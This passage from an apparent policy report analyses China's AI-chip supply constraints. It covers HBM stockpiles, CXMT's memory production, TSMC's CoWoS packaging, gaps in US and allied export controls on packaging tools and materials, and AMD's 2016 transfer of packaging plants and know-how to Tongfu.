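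In Epoch's calculation of what remained, Huawei got 80 per cent of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025 it had produced about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and packaging losses bring the total used to 7.6 million. That would leave 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. But Huawei drew less from the stock because intermediaries brought in more memory during 2025, which raises the number of additional 910Cs to 430,000. Epoch expects the stock to run out by the end of 2026.

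Nearly all these numbers are based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of the stock, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The firm had previously expected the stock to run out a year earlier.

### CXMT's first HBM3E

China's best hope of replacing Samsung is CXMT, which makes ordinary DRAM in Hefei and earned 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. According to Rhodium Group, no Chinese company could make even HBM2E when BIS wrote the rule. BIS put XMC, a smaller company developing HBM with Huawei, on the Entity List under footnote 5, but left CXMT off.

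The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E by the end of August 2026. Two months later Reuters learned that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production before the end of the year. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's stacks worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests CXMT's stacks performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and they are likely to cost more than foreign HBM3E. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to go ahead despite these problems to China's memory shortage and the limits on importing equipment.

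CXMT has made a lot of progress in two years, but it isn't yet a large supplier. No Chinese company was producing HBM in volume as of late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own HBM, but it has not named the manufacturer. The dies could come from CXMT, one of the smaller factories in Huawei's network, or abroad.

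### How many Ascend chips the memory allows

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) argued that HBM had become the main bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. It forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips.

Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is much higher, at 1.5 million Ascend chips, because it includes every kind of memory Huawei can get. The last column of the table shows how many H100s would have the same total TPP as each group.

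| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | memory other than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Two years after the ban, foreign HBM still accounts for 43 per cent of the computing power in this estimate, and Chinese HBM for only 14 per cent. The Chinese share may be too high, because the 240,000 950DTs would need nearly a million working stacks, and Epoch allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip. It is hard to see how a company that was still preparing for limited production at the end of October could have supplied them in time, unless CXMT or XMC had already been supplying an older type of HBM without announcing it.

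Epoch assumes that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei's share of the output will fall from 75 to 65 per cent as other Chinese designers compete for it. On these assumptions, Huawei could use Chinese HBM alone to produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM would shrink from 73 times to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Its total lead, the product of the two, would therefore fall only from about 200 times to 100.

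### Memory or processor dies

It is doubtful that a lack of memory held Huawei back in 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had access to enough dies for 805,000 910Cs a year and that a lack of HBM kept it from using them all, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. But if Epoch is right that 2.8 million stacks were left at the end of the year, Huawei could have built more chips. Either something else limited it, such as packaging, or it was saving memory for 2026.

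The claim is much stronger once the stockpile is gone. A wafer holds about 500 memory dies, enough for some 60 stacks of eight. At CXMT's yield, about 15 of those stacks work, enough for fewer than four 950DTs. A SMIC wafer holds about 140 of the 950's processor dies, each roughly 400 square millimetres. If SMIC's defect density is the same as for the older Ascend dies, of which 40 per cent reportedly worked, about 80 of the 140 are good, enough for 40 chips at two dies per chip. Huawei would therefore need 11 wafers of Chinese memory for each wafer of processors, compared with four at SK Hynix's yield.

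Buyers and sellers are also behaving as if memory were scarce. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent in 2026 as memory costs rose. In trade talks, Beijing has pressed for looser controls on HBM rather than on lithography machines, according to The Decoder.

Yet a shortage of HBM can't explain why Huawei planned only 750,000 of the 950PR, which contains none. At 128 gigabytes per chip, that many 950PRs need as much memory as 8 million phones with 12 gigabytes each, a small fraction of the phones sold in China in a year. If Huawei had many spare processor dies, it could put them in more 950PRs. Dies, packaging or demand are more likely to limit production of the 950PR. Huawei also replaced the 910C's two 665-square-millimetre dies with smaller ones, which makes sense if good dies are hard to get from SMIC. Memory probably limits how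 many high-bandwidth Ascends Huawei can make, but not total Ascend production.

### Designing around HBM

Huawei's 950PR reads memory at 1,600 gigabytes per second, about half as fast as an H100, apparently without using controlled memory. Huawei has not said what kind of memory it uses, but Epoch infers from a photograph that the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM and is probably closer to LPDDR, the type used in phones. The 950PR also has about half the H100's arithmetic speed, so the ratio of memory speed to arithmetic speed is similar in both chips.

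Huawei's 950PR is slow at generating answers. For a single user of a 70-billion-parameter model, it needs 44 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token, compared with 17.5 for Nvidia's H20. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing prompts, where it can handle many tokens together, and reserves HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers. Splitting the work this way lets a data centre get more use out of each HBM stack, and no rule on memory exports can prevent data centres from doing so.

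Newer HBM also provides more bandwidth per stack. A 950DT gets 4,000 gigabytes per second from four stacks, while the 910C gets 3,200 from eight older ones. The smaller version of the 950DT has eight dies in each stack instead of twelve, so it uses a third less memory with the same bandwidth.

The controls also do not cover all the equipment for making stacks. The 2024 rule added machines for creating the vertical connections, but Epoch lists the tools for cutting and bonding dies as uncontrolled and wafer-thinning tools as only lightly restricted. CXMT can therefore buy much of what it needs to improve its stacking, though it has more trouble getting the most advanced tools for making the DRAM itself.

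### The memory shortage of 2026

AI data centres have caused a worldwide memory shortage, which SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM* describes as a once-in-four-decades event. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is considering versions of a future chip with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory instead of the terabyte first reported.

The shortage makes the control easier to sustain. In 2024 Samsung was struggling to get its newest HBM approved by Nvidia and welcomed Chinese customers for its older stacks. Now the three big manufacturers can sell everything they make elsewhere, so the ban costs them little revenue. Smugglers also have to outbid other customers for each stack, although Chinese companies have shown they will pay.

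High prices gave Chinese memory makers a record year, and the profits can pay for new factories and for the wafers CXMT wastes while it learns to make HBM. But high prices also make it more expensive for CXMT to switch wafers from ordinary DRAM, which it already makes well and can sell easily, to HBM, which it makes at a yield of 25 per cent. How fast it expands HBM production will therefore depend partly on how much of the lost DRAM income Beijing and Huawei are willing to cover.

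## TSMC's CoWoS packaging: a chokepoint only partly covered by rules

Processor dies and memory stacks must be joined before an AI company can use them. TSMC does this for most of the world's AI accelerators with CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It developed the method around 2011 for Xilinx, an American company that wanted to combine four dies into one large programmable chip. American rules control the most powerful processor dies and memory that go into the process and the accelerators that come out. They also cover some of the machines and design software used in packaging, but leave most of the other equipment, the materials and the work itself uncontrolled.

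### How CoWoS joins processor and memory

CoWoS fits thousands of wires into a very small space. A stack of HBM3E is about 11 millimetres wide and has 1,024 data lines. If they run side by side towards the processor, each has about 11 micrometres, including the gap to its neighbour. An ordinary substrate, the small circuit board underneath a chip, needs about 20 micrometres per line. TSMC therefore puts an interposer, a thin wiring layer with lines less than a micrometre wide, between the dies and the substrate.

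The H100 has a silicon interposer. TSMC starts with a blank wafer, etches holes roughly 10 micrometres wide and 100 deep, and fills them with copper. These are through-silicon vias, the same kind of vertical connection used in memory stacks. TSMC then adds the wiring with older lithography machines. The interposer has no transistors, so it needs far less precision than a processor.

Next, a bonding machine places each processor die and memory stack on the wafer, accurately enough that thousands of tiny solder bumps line up with the wiring. TSMC melts the solder, fills the gaps with resin and moulds plastic around the dies. A grinder thins the wafer from the back, and an etching machine removes the last of the silicon covering the copper. TSMC adds larger solder bumps to the exposed copper and saws the wafer into modules.

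TSMC, or a partner such as ASE, then solders each module to a substrate. Large packages tend to bend as they cool, because silicon shrinks by about 2.6 parts per million per degree and an ordinary substrate by about 15. When a module 50 millimetres wide cools by 215 degrees, the substrate shrinks about 0.13 millimetres more than the silicon. This puts each edge out of place by nearly 0.07 millimetres, about half the distance between neighbouring bumps. Substrate makers reduce the mismatch by using a glass cloth that hardly expands.

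TSMC and its suppliers test the dies and memory before assembly because a bad part is hard to replace afterwards. If a package has two processor dies and eight memory stacks, and each part has a success rate of 99 per cent, 90 per cent of packages are good. At 97 per cent, only 74 per cent are good, and most of the parts in the failed packages were working. A final test runs the finished chip at full speed.

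Large silicon interposers are fragile, so TSMC uses a version called CoWoS-L for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Its wiring layer is mostly organic material, with small silicon bridges where the dies need the densest connections. Another version, CoWoS-R, has no silicon in the wiring layer.

### Capacity and customers in 2026

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Analysts put it at about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 a year later and 75,000 at the end of 2025. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 ranged from about 90,000 to 130,000. In 2024, TSMC bought a disused display factory in Tainan to add packaging lines, and a TSMC executive said the company could now build a CoWoS plant in about two years, down from three to five.

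Wafer counts are a poor guide to the number of accelerators, because packages keep getting bigger. A wafer has room for roughly 29 packages the size of an H100 but only about 16 Blackwells, though the wafer of Blackwells still provides about a quarter more total processing performance. TSMC has announced wiring layers for 2027 that are 9.5 times as large as the area a lithography machine can expose at once, or about 90 millimetres on each side. A round wafer holds only four or five of these, while the 310-millimetre square panel that TSMC is reportedly developing as a replacement would hold nine.

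Morgan Stanley forecast in July 2025 how customers would divide the world's supply of CoWoS and similar packaging in 2026:

| Customer | Wafers in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 595,000 | 60% |
| Broadcom, mainly for Google and Meta | 150,000 | 15% |
| AMD | 105,000 | 11% |
| Marvell and Alchip, mainly for Amazon | 105,000 | 11% |
| MediaTek, for Google | 20,000 | 2% |

One per cent of this supply, about 10,000 wafers, is enough for 160,000 packages the size of a Blackwell. That is close to the 200,000 AI chips that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. A small change in who gets packaging can therefore matter as much as a large seizure of smuggled chips. Competition authorities have to judge whether one company harms its rivals by reserving most of the supply.

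Four other companies offer comparable packaging.

| Company | Method | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | EMIB, which sets silicon bridges into the substrate | plants in New Mexico and Malaysia; also packages dies from other foundries |
| Samsung | I-Cube, with an interposer or bridges | can supply the processor die, HBM and packaging together |
| ASE | its own wiring layers, and part of the CoWoS work for TSMC | the largest packaging company, based in Taiwan |
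| Amkor | its own wiring layers | main advanced plant in South Korea; expects to start production in Arizona in 2028 |

A chip designer cannot switch packaging companies quickly, because the bump positions, wiring and substrate are designed for one company's process and a new package needs months of testing. Morgan Stanley expected Amkor and ASE to handle about 80,000 of Nvidia's wafers in 2026, which would leave TSMC with more than 85 per cent of Nvidia's packaging.

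All five companies are in the United States, Taiwan or South Korea, and all depend on American tools or customers. Leading-edge packaging therefore meets both conditions for a usable chokepoint. But a Chinese company that cannot buy the service can try to do the work itself, so the strength of the chokepoint depends heavily on what packaging equipment Chinese companies can buy.

### What each rule covers

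The table takes packaging apart and shows what restricts sales to China for each piece.

| Piece | Main restriction | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerator | entry 3A090, by performance | chips below the thresholds |
| Packaging a controlled die for a customer | none on the work; the die and the finished chip need licences | work done by Chinese companies inside China |
| Etching tools for vertical connections | US licence for all of China | slower tools; exports from 33 allied countries |
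| Design software for multi-die packages | US licence for all of China | simpler software |
| Bonding and grinding machines | US licence for certain buyers and uses | most Chinese packaging companies |
| Substrates, film and glass cloth | none aimed at packaging | nearly everything |
| Know-how | US, Taiwanese and South Korean rules on technology | knowledge that staff carry in their heads |
| Reserved capacity | a certification in some US chip licences | every order that needs no licence |

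No rule lists packaging work itself, but according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the foundry rule makes outsourced packaging and test firms (OSATs) responsible for licences, as well as foundries. TSMC's own policy goes further. The Straits Times reports that, in response to BIS's rule of 19 November 2026, TSMC generally doesn't allow advanced packaging even for Chinese designers' 28- and 40-nanometre chips. This policy is the closest thing to a control on packaging services, and TSMC could drop it without anyone's approval.

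### The packaging tools in the December 2024 rule

The December 2024 rule covers two kinds of etching machine for through-silicon vias and one kind of design software. Sellers need a licence to send any of them to China, whoever the buyer is.

The machine that cuts the holes is controlled if it etches silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute, with depth varying by no more than 2 per cent across the wafer, and makes holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. BIS believes that holes in advanced packaging meet this ratio and those in older products do not. A typical silicon interposer has holes 100 micrometres deep and 10 wide, which is exactly the minimum ratio.

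The other machine etches the back of the wafer to expose the copper. It can detect when it has reached the copper and correct for differences in thickness left by the grinder. The rule names this machine, but its preamble announces no new control on grinders or bonders.

CSIS notes that BIS wanted to keep allowing sales of via-making tools for older kinds of chip. The control is therefore narrow, and a machine has to meet every condition to be covered. A machine that etches 7 micrometres a minute takes about 14 minutes to make a hole 100 micrometres deep, while one that etches 6 takes about 17 and falls outside this paragraph of the rules. A Chinese packaging plant could make up for the slower speed with a modest increase in equipment, buying six machines instead of five. It could also avoid vias in the wiring layer altogether by using an organic layer, as CoWoS-R does. It would still need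 memory stacks, which require vias, so the control is a much greater obstacle to making HBM than to packaging it.

The design software is for laying out packages with several dies. It is covered only if it can handle complicated three-dimensional layouts and run simulations that find weakened signals and electromagnetic interference, which engineers need because wires a micrometre apart disturb one another. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens lead this market and all develop much of their software in the United States, so BIS has more leverage over this software than over most packaging machines.

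The foreign direct product rule also covers the etching machines, but it exempts 33 countries, including Japan, unless the exporter has a Chinese parent. Whether a Japanese company may sell a via-etching machine from Japan therefore depends on Japanese law.

### The exclusion in section 744.23

The original version of the EAR's end-use control on advanced chip factories, Section 744.23, seemed to cover packaging and testing as well, because the EAR count assembly and testing as part of "production". A maker of test equipment objected that its machines only check chips after a factory has made them and don't affect how advanced the chips are.

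The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed, and its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added paragraph (a)(5), which excludes assembly, test and packaging if they "do not alter the integrated circuit technology level". A matching exclusion applies to the control on US persons, so an American engineer may support such work in China. The February 2025 version of section 744.23, published as BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, still refers to the exclusion.

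BIS does not define "technology level", and tells companies in doubt to ask for an advisory opinion. The most natural reading is that the term refers to the criteria in BIS's definition of an advanced chip, which for processors are the type of transistor and the manufacturing process. Joining two 7-nanometre dies in one package changes neither their transistors nor the process used to make them, even if the package is much faster than either die. On that reading, CoWoS-style packaging of processors falls within the exclusion.

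The rules treat memory differently. In December 2024, BIS changed the definition of advanced DRAM to include memory with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, measured over the footprint of the whole stack. It explained that the old definition let factories stack layers of DRAM without crossing the limit. A 16-gigabit die of 110 square millimetres has a density of 0.15, but a stack of eight reaches 1.16, four times the limit. Stacking therefore seems to alter the technology level, and a company that stacks HBM in China falls under the end-use control. A month later, BIS tightened the density limit and added a test based on the number of vias in each die.

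The exclusion also affects how BIS reviews licence applications for via-etching machines. BIS normally presumes denial if section 744.23 applies to the buyer, as it should to an HBM factory in China. If neither that section nor another end-use or end-user rule applies, BIS reviews the application case by case, so a Chinese plant that wants the same machine for silicon interposers may have a real chance of getting a licence.

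BIS does treat packaging as production in other parts of the rules. When it decides whether a chip inside a foreign chipmaking machine was made with American tools, it counts packaging and testing as part of making the chip. The December 2024 rule also removed the distinction between front-end and back-end equipment from the control on supplies to Chinese toolmakers. BIS had found that the distinction caused confusion, and worried that parts bought for packaging machines could end up in machines for making dies.

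Together, these rules probably let an American supplier sell a bonding machine without a licence to a Chinese packaging company that wants to join processor dies to memory, as long as that company is not on the Entity List. The same supplier needs a licence to sell listed components to a Chinese company that wants to build its own bonding machines. This makes sense if the aim is to keep China dependent on foreign tools, but not if it is to stop China from packaging accelerators now. Selling the machine is riskier for the supplier if the buyer will use it to fill orders from Huawei, because the Entity List rules can also cover items used to make something a listed company has ordered.

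### Bonding and grinding machines

On the American list, bonders and grinders seem to fit best under entry 3B991, which covers electronics manufacturing equipment that the stricter entry 3B001 leaves out. Sellers generally need no licence to send 3B991 items to China unless they know the machine will serve a prohibited end use or the buyer is on the Entity List. SMIC, which is listed, cannot buy an American bonder without a licence, but an unlisted Chinese packager generally can.

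Most of the important suppliers are not American. Disco, in Japan, dominates grinding and sawing. Besi in the Netherlands, ASMPT in Singapore and Hanmi in South Korea are among the main makers of bonding machines. The foreign direct product rule reaches some of these companies but not others when they supply the Chinese factories that BIS has marked with footnote 5. The table applies the December 2024 text to a 3B991 bonding machine that meets the rule's test for American technology.

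| Shipped from | Seller's home country | US licence for a footnote 5 factory |
|---|---|---|
| Japan or the Netherlands | Japan or the Netherlands | no |
| South Korea | South Korea | no |
| Malaysia | Netherlands | no |
| Malaysia | United States or Singapore | yes |

The South Korean result arises because South Korea, though not among the 33 exempt countries, belongs to group A:5, for which the rule covers only the more sensitive tools in entry 3B993. The third row describes a real case, since Besi makes many of its machines in Malaysia. An American competitor in the same industrial park would need a licence for an equivalent machine.

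The allies' lists do not fill this gap. Japan's 23 additions of July 2023 cover cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. The Dutch list of September 2023 covers lithography and certain deposition tools, and the Netherlands added measurement and inspection equipment in 2025. Neither country's list includes bonding or grinding. *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) examines the legal tools that allied governments have and the difficulty of aligning them with American requirements. Japan and the Netherlands do not yet have a U.S. list of bonders or grinders to adopt, because the United States controls these machines mainly by buyer.

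Taiwan can also block some sales based on who the buyer is. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted companies, so a Taiwanese toolmaker needs a permit to supply either with controlled goods. Like the American Entity List, Taiwan's list does not cover an unlisted packaging company that works for them unless the authorities can show the connection.

### Substrates, film and glass cloth

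Some of the tightest chokepoints in packaging are materials. The substrate under an accelerator has a stiff core with many thin layers of wiring on each side. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, has by most estimates over 95 per cent of the market for the film that insulates those layers. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, makes about 90 per cent of the low-expansion glass cloth used in substrates. The cloth ran short in 2025 as packages grew, and even Apple and Nvidia had trouble securing enough.

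No American control singles out these materials. The EAR do not apply to them if they contain no significant American content and do not result from listed American technology. Section 744.23 can cover even ordinary materials of American origin sent to an advanced factory, but its packaging exclusion exempts shipments to most substrate makers and packagers.

Japan could restrict the film or the cloth, and by market share alone it would have more leverage than it has in most chipmaking tools. But Ajinomoto's film is in practically every PC and server processor, so a ban would hit ordinary computers assembled in China, including those of American companies, and give Beijing a strong reason to retaliate with its own controls on materials. The glass cloth is a better candidate because large packages need it most, but high-end phones use it too. Chinese fibreglass companies are already trying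 to make substitutes, and the shortage gives them willing customers even without export controls.

### Know-how

The American technology control covers information needed to develop or produce a chip in entry 3A090. Instructions for assembling a particular accelerator could qualify, since production includes assembly. But the EAR limit such controls to information specifically responsible for the controlled performance. A general method for placing dies accurately or keeping a package flat is used for many uncontrolled products, and a Taiwanese company may have developed it without any American technology.

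In December 2023 Taiwan's government published a list of 22 national core technologies. It includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres or below and, separately, advanced packaging at wafer level and for optical chips, along with the special materials and equipment they need. Anyone who steals trade secrets in these fields for China faces 5 to 12 years in prison. Taiwanese companies also need government approval to invest in China or transfer technology there. The list protects secrets but does not restrict whose chips TSMC may package or how much capacity a customer may have.

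South Korea's list of national core technologies covers the design, manufacture, stacking, assembly and inspection of DRAM at the 30-nanometre class or finer. A company that developed such technology with public money needs government approval to export it. A company that developed it without public money has to notify the government, which can still block the transfer. The list suits HBM well because much of the secret know-how in HBM is in the stacking.

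Such laws work better against companies and formal transfers than against individuals. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. They alleged that one engineer had copied out hundreds of process steps by hand, a method customs officers could not have detected.

### The case for controlling more of it

Packaging offers a way around the controls on lithography. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* warns that a package of less capable chips can match or exceed the most advanced ones, and describes this as an opportunity for China to design around American restrictions. Huawei has already done this on a small scale with the 910C, which uses two dies to reach about four fifths of an H200's processing performance.

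Packaging can make up for only part of a generation's lag in manufacturing. Matching Nvidia's B200 by this measure would take six of Huawei's older dies, which together cover about 4,000 square millimetres. The largest CoWoS wiring layer that TSMC planned for 2026 is about 4,700 square millimetres, so even TSMC would have room for only about six memory stacks beside them. Such a package would also use far more electricity than a B200.

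A stronger reason for controls is that better packaging machines would reduce Huawei's losses. If Huawei has 1.6 million good dies and loses a quarter of its 910Cs in packaging, as Allen estimated, it ends up with 600,000. If it cut the losses to a tenth, it would have 720,000. Those 120,000 extra chips would need no more dies or HBM, the two things that other export controls are most meant to keep from Huawei. Good bonding and inspection machines may therefore be worth more to Huawei than to a company that can order more memory.

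### The case against

China is much stronger in ordinary packaging than in lithography. It has about a quarter of the world's packaging and testing business, and its companies know how to run large plants and get the most out of imperfect machines. Bonding and grinding tools also come from more suppliers than advanced lithography machines. To restrict these tools, the United States would need at least Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea to act together, and a company left out of the agreement would gain the customers the others lost.

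The same machines also package chips for phones, cars and power supplies. A flip-chip bonder can place a phone processor or one die of a two-die Ascend AI chip. BIS could set a threshold for placement accuracy, but phone makers also want increasing accuracy, so BIS would have to revise the threshold or it would soon cover machines used for consumer products.

Controls may also speed up the search for substitutes. Whitney's (2024) study of advanced packaging, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argues that the restrictions have accelerated Chinese efforts to "design out" American technology by switching to other suppliers, which could harm American leadership in the field. Companies had made the same complaint to BIS after the first controls of 2022, and the bureau partly accepted it. In 2023 it adopted a presumption of approval under section 744.23 where an uncontrolled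 foreign product could do the same job, so that American companies would not lose sales when blocking them made no difference to China.

This argument is most persuasive for machines where American companies have a large share but face competent rivals, such as some inspection tools. Bonding and grinding have less American technology to design out. A Chinese packager that already uses Disco's grinders and Besi's bonders will not change suppliers because Washington has restricted American ones. For the same reason, an American ban that allies did not join would hardly affect Chinese packaging. American companies are strongest in via etching and design software, which is probably why BIS began there.

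A broad ban on packaging equipment thus looks hard to justify. Narrowing the exclusion in section 744.23 would be more promising. BIS could say that the exclusion does not apply when a plant joins HBM to a processor that meets the thresholds in 3A090. American suppliers could still equip lines for phone and car chips but would need a licence for a line they knew would package AI accelerators. The change would close an odd gap in the rules, which bar American engineers from helping to make an advanced die in China but let them help package it.

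It would have the usual weakness of end-use controls, because a buyer can say that a line is for phones. But the products are easier to tell apart than 7- and 28-nanometre wafers. A supplier that installs and calibrates a bonding machine normally sees the size of the package and whether it has memory stacks around the processor, which phone chips lack.

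## Tongfu and AMD's packaging plants: knowledge already transferred

A Chinese company that wants to package AI chips needs know-how as well as machines. Tongfu Microelectronics got some of its know-how from AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival in AI accelerators. In 2016 AMD sold Tongfu control of its two packaging plants, along with a permanent licence to the technology in use there. Export controls can't undo that transfer, though American law still applies to much of what Tongfu might do with the knowledge.

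### The sale of the two plants

The plants are in Suzhou, near Shanghai, and in Penang, Malaysia. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2015), a notice to investors, the deal valued them at $436 million, and Tongfu was to pay about $371 million for 85 per cent of each. The sale closed on 29 April 2016, and AMD kept the remaining 15 per cent (AMD, *8-K*, 2016). The managers and about 1,700 employees went with the plants (AMD, 2015), so Tongfu gained people who already knew how to package high-end processors. AMD had given up control of its wafer factories in 2008 and wanted to concentrate on design.

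Tongfu (通富微电) explained the financing and the licence to China's securities regulator in its *关于《中国证监会行政许可项目审查一次反馈意见通知书》之反馈意见回复* (2016). Tongfu committed $100 million, while the "Big Fund", a state fund for the chip industry, committed $278 million, nearly three quarters of the total. Tongfu still got control because it owned just over half of one holding company, which owned just over half of another.

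The US committee that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses did not examine the deal, according to *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The committee's authority over two plants in Asia would have been doubtful anyway. An early draft of the 2018 law that widened the committee's powers would have covered technology licences to foreign joint ventures, but Congress dropped that part and left such transfers to export controls.

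### What AMD licensed

AMD's licence to the plants is free, worldwide and irrevocable. It covers the patents, trade secrets and other technology that AMD owned and was using at the two plants on the day the sale closed, and the plants may use them for any customer. The licence continues even if one side ends the agreement because the other broke it. The plants' right to use AMD's trademarks is much weaker and ends if AMD's stake falls below 5 per cent.

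The licence allows the plants to use the technology only in their own operations and to pass it on only in narrow circumstances. They may improve it, but only for internal use, and they have no right to anything AMD developed later. In 2022 the Penang company announced a new 2 billion ringgit site at Batu Kawan, in the same state. The published terms do not make clear whether the licence covers a new site.

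Tongfu listed 61 core patents, with application dates from 1992 to 2013. Most concern ordinary packages for PC and server processors, in which the die sits face down on a substrate. They cover steps such as spreading resin under the die, attaching a metal lid and keeping the substrate flat. One covers through-silicon vias, but none of the titles mentions joining a processor to HBM. AMD's first graphics chip with HBM, which ASE assembled from 2015, is not among the products listed for the two plants. Patents usually last 20 years from application, and 40 of the 61 applications are now older than that, so anyone can probably use those inventions.

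Wilcox calls the licensed processes a foundation for advanced packaging. That is fair, because a company that can't keep a large substrate flat can't build an accelerator. But the licence did not give Tongfu anything like CoWoS, and the trained staff and AMD's continuing orders were probably worth more than the licence. Liao reports in the essay *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* that the Penang plant has since passed validation for packaging a 3-nanometre product with several dies. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips only in 2022, so the plant's staff must have kept learning long after the licence's cut-off date.

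### Huawei as a customer

Wilcox reports that the 2016 filing lists HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, as an important Tongfu customer, in a passage that refers to the former AMD plants. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List three years later. Within months of the sale, the Penang plant was also producing for Broadcom, and the Suzhou plant for the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Tongfu forecast that customers other than AMD would bring in about a third of the plants' revenue by 2021.

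Nobody has documented that Tongfu used AMD's technology for Huawei. Wilcox found no public filing that shows it, and Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether Penang packages Ascend chips. Wilcox also points to a Malaysian plan to install Ascend chips, which the government announced in May 2025 and withdrew within a day. That is weak evidence, because a data centre's location has little to do with where its chips were packaged.

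As long as AMD owns at least 5 per cent of the plants, they need the consent of AMD's directors to form a strategic partnership with one of AMD's direct competitors. Huawei would seem to count as one, since it designs server processors and AI chips, though an ordinary packaging order might not amount to a partnership.

### Which transfers still need a licence

Wilcox argues, correctly in practice, that export controls are designed for flows of items and so cannot reach technology that a contract has already transferred. But Wilcox overstates the case by concluding that no existing control restricts how Tongfu uses the technology for customers other than AMD.

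AMD's licence covers the use of AMD's property but is not an export licence, and the companies knew the difference. The 2015 purchase agreement gave AMD 60 days to decide whether the deal, or the plants' later work for AMD, required any export licences. If AMD decided that any were required, the sale could not close without them.

American technology remains subject to the EAR after it leaves the United States. The patents are an exception, because the EAR do not cover published information, but the rules can cover unpublished know-how such as machine settings and test methods. Tongfu would need an American licence to give Huawei any of AMD's documents that are subject to the EAR.

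A chip packaged for Huawei would probably need a licence under the foreign direct product rule if the plant relies on American-designed machines, even though packaging it does not require handing over the documents. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate General Prohibition 10, because Huawei had probably obtained them illegally. A company that packages Ascend dies would run a similar risk.

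The contract and the export rules therefore restrict different things:

| Step | Does AMD's 2016 licence allow it? | Is a US export licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Suzhou uses the 2016 technology for an unlisted Chinese customer | yes | usually not |
| Suzhou uses it for Huawei | yes | probably, for the finished chip |
| Tongfu copies it to another of its plants in China | no | usually not |
| AMD sends instructions for packaging a new accelerator in entry 3A090 | no, this would be new technology | yes, if they are specific to the controlled chip |
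| Suzhou buys a listed via-etching machine | does not apply | yes |
| Suzhou buys an ordinary bonding machine | does not apply | usually not |

BIS would struggle to find out what happens inside a plant in Suzhou, but Tongfu has a lot to lose. Tongfu Microelectronics (2026) reports that AMD has provided more than half of its sales in recent years and that its five largest suppliers are mainly foreign. AMD also depends on Tongfu. It bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint ventures in the first nine months of 2025, and Wilcox thinks no other packager could take on that volume. The foundry rule has not cut AMD off from Tongfu, because AMD is an approved designer.

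As of April 2026, Tongfu was not on any US export control list. If BIS wanted to slow Tongfu's progress, it could require licences for new tools while allowing AMD's orders to continue, much as it did with Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China. AMD probably could not repeat the 2016 deal with a plant that does advanced packaging, because US Treasury rules have barred Americans since January 2025 from entering joint ventures with Chinese companies for such work.

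### Chinese packaging in 2026

Tongfu is one of several Chinese companies trying to offer an equivalent of CoWoS. Packaging is 2.5D when the dies sit side by side on a shared wiring layer, and 3D when they are stacked.

| Company | Position | US Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| JCET | China's largest packager and among the top three worldwide; developing 2.5D and 3D packaging | not listed by the end of 2025 |
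| Tongfu | packages AMD's processors; expanding in wafer-level packaging and high-performance chips | not listed in April 2026 |
| Huatian | spending about 10 billion yuan on a site for AI chips, memory and other products; wants to speed up volume production of 2.5D packages | not listed by the end of 2025 |
| SJ Semiconductor | one of China's most mature 2.5D producers; most of the money from its share offering is for 3D packaging | listed since December 2020 |

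The Entity List has not kept SJ Semiconductor from becoming a leader in chip packaging. The company might have grown faster with unrestricted access to American tools, but most bonding and grinding machines come from outside the United States, so the listing cut off less than it would have for a chip factory.

Smaller companies, including specialist packagers and start-ups, are joining the effort, Li (2026) reports in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*. Tongfu has also patented its own methods for hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts directly, without solder. One method separates bonded dies by etching grooves from both sides of the wafer, according to SemiWiki's *Tongfu Microelectronics is investing in hybrid bonding intellectual property*. However, a patent is not evidence that Tongfu can do this reliably in a factory.

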